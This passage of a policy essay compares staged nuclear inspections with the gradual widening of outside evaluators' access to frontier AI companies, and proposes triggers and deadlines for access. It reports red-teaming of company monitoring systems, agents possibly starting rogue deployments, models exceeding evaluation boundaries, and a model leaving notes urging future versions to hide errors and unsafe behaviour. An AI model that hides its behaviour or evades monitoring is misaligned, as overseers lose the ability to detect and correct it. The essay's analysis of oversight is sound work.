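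Iran's conditions now had little to do with how inspectors had behaved at the sites they had visited. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's demands were met. On 29 November the head of its nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). By then the IAEA had been unable to check the stockpile for more than 17 months.

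Gharibabadi also suggested that the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. This may be an excuse, but it is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Iran had the best military reason to close the sites that inspectors most needed to see, because a thorough inspection of a bombed plant would show an attacker what to hit next as well as whether the uranium was still there.

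### Trust, money and political change

The four cases give little evidence that success in early stages leads a host to allow later ones. The best evidence comes from Argentina and Brazil, whose visits in 1987 and 1988 preceded Collor's renunciation of nuclear explosives and the joint inspections, and may have made both easier. But the two countries had begun cooperating in 1980, and civilian governments had replaced military ones before the first visit. Better relations could explain both the visits and what followed. The same doubt applies to South Africa and the INF Treaty, where the decision to disarm came before the inspectors arrived.

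The uranium purchase is a better test in one respect, because monitors made dozens of visits under rules that specified what they could see. If a good record led to wider access, monitors should have come closer to entering the cutting rooms and the dismantlement plants as the visits went on. One Russian plant was interested in demonstrating how to cover the weapons parts, but the ministry in Moscow had not approved it. Money and negotiation did more to widen access than the record did, but they also had a limit. Russia sold access to its blending plants and kept its warhead designs out of the deal.

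In Iran and North Korea, events outside the inspection scheme destroyed whatever trust it had created. Iran ended the wider inspection rules in 2021, after inspectors had worked under them for more than five years, and the inspectors' conduct was not the main cause. A change of leadership at an AI company, or a damaging publication by another evaluator, could just as easily end the company's trust in an evaluator.

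### What the schemes put off

| Case | What the parties put off | Where the dangerous material was meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | A complete count of nuclear material | In both countries, under their own control |
| Uranium purchase | Access to warhead dismantlement | On its way to the United States as diluted fuel |
| North Korea | An account of past plutonium | In North Korea |
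| Iran after June 2025 | The damaged sites and the 60% uranium | In Iran, out of inspectors' sight |

In North Korea and Iran, the question that had made inspection urgent was also the hardest to negotiate, so the parties put it off. The North Korean case is more complicated, because the deferred question was about plutonium but the dispute that ended the framework was about uranium. Still, full compliance would have given inspectors wider rights and more reason to look beyond the frozen plants, so the delay probably made it easier for North Korea to keep secrets about both materials.

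Argentina and Brazil did the reverse. They opened the most worrying places first, but only to visits too shallow to reveal many secrets, and allowed deeper inspection later. Other hosts could do the same. An AI company, for example, could show an evaluator every kind of record on the first day, including incident logs, but let it read only a small sample of each.

Delay also does less harm when the danger shrinks in the meantime. The uranium purchase kept moving material out of Russia even when monitors were absent. In Iran, each month without inspections gave the government more time to move or hide its stockpile. An AI company that keeps its logs closed while it trains stronger models is closer to Iran's position, because the models that inspectors need to understand keep changing while they wait.

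### Why four cases cannot give a success rate

These four cases, two of them successes, are too few to show how often staged inspection works. Even if they were a random sample, two successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. They are not a random sample, because they are well known partly for ending in a striking success or a crisis. They also leave out every host that refused even a first stage.

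Whether these agreements succeeded also depends on the measure used. The North Korean framework failed to prevent a bomb but held back plutonium production for eight years. The uranium purchase removed weapons material, although monitors were never allowed to watch a warhead being dismantled. The record also doesn't show what any of the four hosts would have done if the other side had insisted on everything at once. North Korea might have refused and kept making plutonium, or it might have given way.

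## How outside evaluators' access to frontier models has widened

Outside evaluators of frontier AI have gained access faster than nuclear inspectors did. In early 2023 they could query an unreleased model. By October 2026, six of them had laptops, office space and internal accounts at Anthropic. The terms of access varied a good deal, and evaluators often learned much more than they could publish.

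### Early tests and first reviews, 2023 to 2025

METR says it began as ARC Evals, a project within a research nonprofit, and took its present name in December 2023. Earlier that year it had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, mostly with black-box methods.

Governments soon began similar tests. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation of a model. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software development. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The American institute had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release.

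The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's staff got early access, which helped them understand the system's structure, and later tested the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two security flaws the company had not known about.

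In most of this work, outsiders tested a model or a product. In October 2025 METR published two documents that instead examined a company's reasoning. One contained METR's advice on OpenAI's tests of the dangers of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, along with OpenAI's response. The other was METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report. According to METR, Anthropic's evidence included trials with models that researchers had trained to misbehave and observations of models already in use. An evaluator who could only query the finished model could not have checked most of this evidence.

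In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI still described outside assessment mainly as a way to confirm its claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, or to provide additional evidence about them. That leaves the company to decide which claims need checking.

### One researcher inside Anthropic

In March 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers, David Rein, had spent three weeks *red-teaming* some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered his questions throughout.

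Rein found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time the account appeared. METR (2026) concluded that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise also produced examples of covert attacks that Anthropic could use to improve its monitoring.

Rein's report was 26 pages long. Anthropic received all of it, but only some of his colleagues at METR could read it, and only in redacted form, according to METR (2026). So METR could not use everything its employee had learned. Because Anthropic had extended its trust to one person, it would be hard to replace him with a colleague. METR published more detailed findings in May.

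### Internal models at four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their AI agents. The testing took place in February and March 2026.

The report examines whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the company that runs them. It considers means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the chance. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work, which let it collect some evidence without relying on what the four companies chose to share.

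Each company received a private report and could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose. None had editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. A company could therefore keep a damaging fact confidential but could not rewrite METR's conclusion. METR had more freedom than Rein had in March, though it was examining a broader subject and had less need to publish the details of any one security system.

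For its next evaluation, the June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report, so METR could reuse part of that exercise. But the conditions were tighter than before. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary because of the sensitive information involved. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the summary.

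### Two engagements inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, outside researchers worked inside OpenAI on two projects. The first was an investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one researcher from another nonprofit spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

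The three researchers had far more material than they could read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in August that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong. A few more weeks might have helped the investigation more than access to another set of records.

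The second project, a pilot, ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave, each sent one person to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The pair could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

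METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's AI monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Their findings applied only to the system as it stood on 21 July, because OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

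OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future. Keeping a monitoring system's weak points secret is reasonable, since a model or an attacker might exploit them, but this doesn't explain why readers could not know whether OpenAI had removed anything.

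The pilot was similar to Rein's work at Anthropic in duration and subject, and both produced a long private report. METR had ended its account of Rein's work by inviting other frontier developers to try a similar exercise, so OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data

METR ran a longer assessment at Anthropic from 12 August, the day after the OpenAI pilot ended, to 29 October, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly for data analysis.

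The assessment covered models the public could not use. Three of them had finished training between July and October, so METR was examining some of Anthropic's newest systems soon after they were trained. It also saw data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use within the company.

This mix of evidence was useful because the different kinds gave different impressions of the acceleration. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. The two figures measure different things, because a researcher can write code much faster without making the next model arrive much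 sooner. But an evaluator who had only interviewed staff could easily have overestimated the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Unlike in the OpenAI pilot, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see how much of the argument relied on withheld evidence.

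### Anthropic's three tiers

While this assessment was under way, Anthropic announced more permanent arrangements. On 15 October it explained its reasons for working with outside evaluators. It wanted to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would therefore get deep access and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic hoped to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

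It was developing three tiers, which Reuters described as follows.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

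Publication rights change most between the first tier and the second. An evaluator in the second tier can already publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, and promotion to the third mainly lets it see more. Permission to publish is therefore separate from the level of access, at least in the upper tiers.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic has given the six researchers roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It has also encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Outsiders often do not know which documents to request, so an engineer who mentions a problem in conversation may be more useful to them than another database.

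Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on access. According to Reuters, METR said its report on Anthropic would describe the scope and limits of its work.

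When Anthropic placed SecureBio in the first tier, SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic will consider wider rights after SecureBio's current review, but it has not promised them or said what result would be good enough. It was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

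### OpenAI's first phase

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each agreement has its own scope, and they share little beyond some general rules, such as those on secure workspaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

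#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is to send six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

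The team can examine selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), the access covers only the models, periods and questions that both sides have agreed on. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

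Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI has said that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo plans two public reports, and it can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

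#### Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. The pilot covers the tests OpenAI runs after training to look for deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce will therefore judge OpenAI's tests as well as its models.

Transluce's staff are to work on site with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They will be able to read raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. It covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace, but otherwise pays them nothing.

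The agreement between Transluce and OpenAI has an unusually clear procedure for requesting more access. Transluce can make requests during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant them. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

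The public will learn less than the committee. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results, however worrying, about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it could report them to the committee.

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the pilot does not provide employee-level access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, that assessment would last about eight weeks, cover more models, give deeper access to OpenAI's tests and show how the test results affect decisions to release a model. The two organisations have not settled the details.

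#### METR and Goodfire

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest *reinforcement learning* run to date. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can examine saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. It can also set its own priorities within that run.

In October, METR published a proposal for a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one OpenAI had agreed to, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also covers a company's internal incidents and whether training may hide evidence of worse problems. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but in November they were still discussing its scope.

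Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will watch training runs, help to correct unwanted behaviour and publish some of what they learn. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This work is closer to technical help than to inspection, though it may make OpenAI's models safer.

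### How much time evaluators had

Multiplying the length of an engagement by the size of the team gives a rough measure of effort. One person working full time for a week is one person-week.

| Engagement | People and time | Approximate person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring, published March 2026 | One for three weeks | 3 |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Three for six days on site | 4 |
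| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Two for three weeks | 6 |
| Pace of research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Two and a half for 11 weeks | 28 |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six | 26 a month |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six for four months | 100 |

The last two figures assume that all six people work full time. If they worked only half time, Apollo's team would still have about 17 times as much time as Rein had. An evaluator with that much time can follow up a strange result or repeat a test that failed.

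The table does not show how much freedom the evaluators had. A month of METR's time at Anthropic may be more useful than a month of Apollo's at OpenAI, because METR can talk to more people and look into problems that neither side anticipated. But Apollo may learn more about its four questions, because it has already studied the same kind of misbehaviour with OpenAI.

### Less certain access for governments

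Government evaluators did not get all of these gains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. OpenAI said it had since corrected a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the result. But AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards itself, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). It had access to the model but did not get the right configuration in time.

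In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times it had caused concern in the British government. Within about five weeks, Anthropic gave METR the widest access it has granted to any outside evaluator.

### What led companies to widen access

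An evaluator's track record is the explanation that best fits the gradual widening of access, and METR's history at Anthropic gives it some support. METR received employee-level access after reviewing the company's risk reports for a year and having one of its staff work inside the company for three weeks. Apollo had completed several joint projects with OpenAI on covert misbehaviour before OpenAI agreed to admit six people from Apollo.

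But a good record was not enough to keep access, and it was not always necessary to gain it. Anthropic refused AISI access to Mythos 5.1, even though AISI had been testing its models since at least 2024. OpenAI continued with outside testing after two of its testing partners reported incidents in which models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of an evaluation, and its account of those incidents called for closer collaboration (OpenAI, 2026). This suggests that companies have reasons besides a good record for letting evaluators in. It doesn't show that they ignore carelessness, because some of the fault may have been OpenAI's, or nobody's.

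Incidents are one such reason. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the three researchers would have had nothing to investigate, and they reached OpenAI's offices within weeks rather than after years of good conduct. It is less clear whether the attack led to the separate monitoring pilot, which began only days after the attack became public. That left little time to agree on the terms, so OpenAI and the evaluators had probably started planning the pilot earlier, though the published accounts don't settle this.

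The attack also had a less direct effect. Altman made his September promise after its details had alarmed people across the AI industry, and in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. The incident, public concern and competition between the two companies all encouraged the promise, but nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

Anthropic was already giving METR deeper access before it made its public pledge. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research began a month earlier. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the process was separate from the embedded evaluators, and that the two sides had started it earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to accelerate.

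Publication rights changed more suddenly. In the week of the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations over what evaluators could publish. METR's record can't have improved much in those few weeks, so the change more likely came from Anthropic's September pledge, the attention it attracted, and pressure from evaluators.

Political pressure probably helped turn the promises into agreements. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment, and both mentioned it when they announced their programmes. OpenAI wrote only that the assessments supported its commitments under the accord, so ITPro read too much into the reference when it took it as an admission that politics had forced the company to act. A company might mention such a commitment even if it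 had already planned the work.

California sued OpenAI the same week as the November announcement, and its attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. The lawsuit probably did not lead to the agreements, since OpenAI could hardly have negotiated with four organisations in a few days. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, recalled that during his last week at the company he saw evaluators bargain with it for small improvements in access.

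SecureBio's case may eventually give better evidence of whether a good record earns an evaluator wider access. If Anthropic widens SecureBio's rights after the present review, and no new incident or political demand explains the decision, SecureBio's conduct would be the most likely reason. Transluce's second assessment will be less informative here, because OpenAI announced plans for it before the first began.

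## Who opens the next stage, and how soon

SecureBio may get wider rights at Anthropic after its current review, and Transluce intends to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a longer assessment. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test that the evaluator must pass first. Each company will decide after looking at how the first stage went, and can take as long as it likes.

A slow decision to open the next stage of inspection does more harm in AI than it did at most missile bases, because a base inspected a year late probably still holds the same type of missile, while an AI company may have replaced its best model several times by then.

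### What the host decides

An AI company that invites outside evaluators makes most of the important choices. It picks the organisation, must agree to the scope, and can turn down individual members of the team. OpenAI, for example, can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. A company also controls which of its employees the evaluators meet, what it removes from their report and whether they come back. Each of these powers has a legitimate use, but together they let a company steer evaluators away from an awkward subject without refusing them outright.

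METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes how this affects an evaluator. The four participating companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could leave at any point, without anyone outside knowing, until it approved the release of its non-public information. By then METR had prepared a private report for each company, so a company could have seen METR's findings before deciding whether to stay.

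There is no sign that any company left, but readers need to allow for the possibility. If 20 companies in every 100 had a serious problem that METR would find, and half of those 20 left after seeing their private report, the public would hear about 90 companies, ten of which had a serious problem. The rate would look like 11% when it was really 20%.

METR also held back in smaller ways. It disclosed redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some details that supported its main claims were redacted without readers being told. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

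METR says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit and its later judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions, which were not reassuring. It found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Even so, a company that decides whether to invite an evaluator back can influence the current report without being able to veto it.

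Some companies have had more direct influence. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, the company announced its first agreements, and many AI safety researchers objected that the agreements fell far short of his promise.

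Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, according to an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an outsider might see what staff were worried about. thezvi objects that no one will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Such checks are one of the main reasons to put an evaluator inside a company, and testing a model cannot show whether the company follows its rules.

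Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects to OpenAI setting different terms for each evaluator, with very different amounts of time and access. It compares the agreements with a standard METR published in October. METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying the same question.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for agreed scopes. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said they would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI points out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. It drew up its procedures with their advice, and says it was balancing access against security and confidentiality.

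A defined scope can also help the evaluator. Before its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research had proposed that embedded evaluators try to confirm or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. Six people are more likely to reach a firm answer if they have four questions to investigate rather than a whole company. But they may miss problems outside those questions, and OpenAI had to agree to the questions.

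The two sides disagree less about the facts than the argument suggests. Transluce itself has said its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo called its pilot a first step towards broader rights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. So the first phase does not deliver what Altman promised, and it is still unclear whether it will lead to employee-level access or substitute for it.

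Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, thinks the current access will replace what Altman pledged. He called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, found METR's terms extremely narrow but thought the projects reasonable if better ones follow. OpenAI could have answered Korbak by publishing a date for employee-level access or a condition for granting it. The most specific plan so far is for Transluce to return, but that is not yet settled.

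### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak was one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. All three had been closely involved in the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the three had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Korbak and Mikita Balesni, another of the three, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators, but OpenAI rejects that account.

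Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who answers an evaluator's question fully may break a rule about sensitive information. Unless the messages become public, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers were careless or the rules were too strict.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make it harder to learn anything from OpenAI's staff. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak up and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If five employees know about a problem and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to 41%.

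OpenAI's rules for evaluators' conversations with employees help evaluators who already know whom to ask, but a nervous engineer is unlikely to volunteer for the approved list. Written protection for employees who talk to evaluators in good faith would probably do more to get that engineer to speak.

### Who pays, and what else they buy

An evaluator that depends on the companies it examines for its income has a reason to be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC whether an auditor would stop getting work after publishing an unfavourable report.

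The difficulty is clearest in Anthropic's choice of Accenture, which owns Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. This other business with Anthropic seems to make Accenture the kind of evaluator that the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would exclude.

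Anthropic has been open about the problem. It said it was paying because the work was important and urgent and there was no settled way to fund evaluators. In the long term it would prefer the money to come from a common pool or from governments. Accenture also has many other clients and a reputation to protect, so it may be less dependent on Anthropic than a small firm would be. But Anthropic still chooses and pays its own evaluator, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did with their inspectors before researchers changed the system.

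Donations can replace a company's fees. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and its commitments in the six months to August 2026 came to about five times as much. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Yet METR held back in its Frontier Risk Report because it needed access, which donors cannot supply. Paying evaluators from a common fund would therefore solve only part of the problem if each company could still decide whom to readmit.

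According to thezvi, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but the possibility of another offer still gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. This matters less while Goodfire works mainly as a technical helper.

### What American law would take out of the company's hands

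The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves companies with almost full control over their inspections. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary and makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. A company that signed it can still choose a friendly auditor, agree to a narrow scope and open the next stage whenever it likes. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and has praised the industry's "self-policing".

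American legislators have concentrated on who counts as an evaluator. In June 2025 the policy nonprofit Fathom proposed *independent verification organisations*, which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could become dependent on the large companies for revenue and approve everything they evaluate.

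California has gone furthest. In September 2026 its governor signed two bills involving these organisations. SB 813 sets up what the state calls the first framework of its kind in the country, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day of the signing. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps in the same direction.

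Licensing or registering auditors can stop a company from hiring someone unqualified and calling the result an audit, but it does not by itself oblige the company to show a qualified auditor anything. To shift control of the next stage away from the company, a law would also have to set a minimum level of access or let someone else decide when access widens.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would bring in licensed verification organisations nationwide. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and it had not become law by October. Fathom helped draft it. OpenAI supports the part about verification organisations and has said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments to state rules. OpenAI's support makes some form of licensing more likely, but companies may accept licensed evaluators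 more readily than evaluators who can decide for themselves what to see.

Courts could also widen access. California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. A state that sues a company can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents, which no embedded evaluator can do. But a lawsuit usually comes long after the harm and can take years.

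### What changes during a year's wait

One way to measure the progress of AI models is by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months. If it doubles every *d* months, then after a wait of *w* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*w*/*d*)

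In a scheme with three stages and a six-month wait before each of the last two, the evaluator reaches the third stage after 12 months. With *d* = 4, the length of task that models can handle doubles three times in that period, an eightfold increase. A company whose best model could handle two-hour tasks on the first day would have one that could handle 16-hour tasks by the time the evaluator got full access.

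A wait of this length is realistic. METR got employee-level access a year after its first review of an Anthropic risk report, although it had some deeper access in between.

The eightfold figure is uncertain. In January 2026 METR put the recent doubling time at 89 days, which would mean growth of about seventeenfold in a year. At the doubling time of about seven months that it had found for 2019 to 2025, growth would be just over threefold. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so it is hard to check whether the trend has continued. And a model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. To be credited with a given task length, a model usually has to complete only half of the tasks of that length, and that success rate may be too low for some kinds of sabotage.

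Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capability index, found that the leading model stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. At that rate, there would be about seven new leaders a year.

This figure can mislead too. A new leader may beat the old one by a trivial margin. The lead also passes between companies, so an evaluator at one company would see fewer new models than the index suggests. On the other hand, companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and an index of published results doesn't cover those months.

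Supporters of gradual widening can reasonably reply that a company's trust in an evaluator concerns the evaluator's people and computers, so it carries over from one model to the next. Anthropic does not have to start again with METR whenever it trains a new Claude. On this view, the year's wait happens only once, and every later assessment benefits from it.

The host's trust carries over from one model to the next better than the evaluator's knowledge does, because findings about last year's model may not apply to this year's. An evaluator who arrives late has also missed the training of the model now in use. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might never find out how that habit began.

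The reply also implies that if trust carries over between models, some of it should carry over between companies, which companies may like less. METR has handled secret information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a fifth company would have little reason to make METR wait another year.

### A design with five parts

A contract could keep the stages but make it harder for the company to stall. The design below has five parts, each meant to address a different weakness of gradual widening.

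| Part | Failure it should prevent | Closest example today |
|---|---|---|
| Written trigger | The two sides disagree about whether a stage went well | Transluce's planned return to OpenAI, which has a rough date but no published condition |
| Deadline | The company delays by doing nothing | The default start of some factory inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Security test | The company waits a year to learn whether an evaluator is careless | METR's yearly tests and audits of its own systems |
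| Wider access after an incident | Evaluators learn of a danger only at the next planned stage | OpenAI's voluntary invitation to investigators after the Hugging Face attack |
| Outside arbiter | The company rules on its own objections | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is only partly outside |

#### Triggers and deadlines

A *written trigger* might require the evaluator to have passed a security test within the past year, delivered one report and had no unexplained leaks. It should not depend on what the report found, or the evaluator would have a reason to find nothing. The company loses some flexibility, since it cannot foresee every reason to doubt an evaluator, and an evaluator might meet the written conditions while behaving badly in some other way.

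The deadline can shorten the delay. Suppose the next stage opens after 60 days unless the company objects in writing with specific reasons. If it doesn't object, the evaluator gets through both waits in about four months, and the length of task that models can complete would double once during the waits instead of three times.

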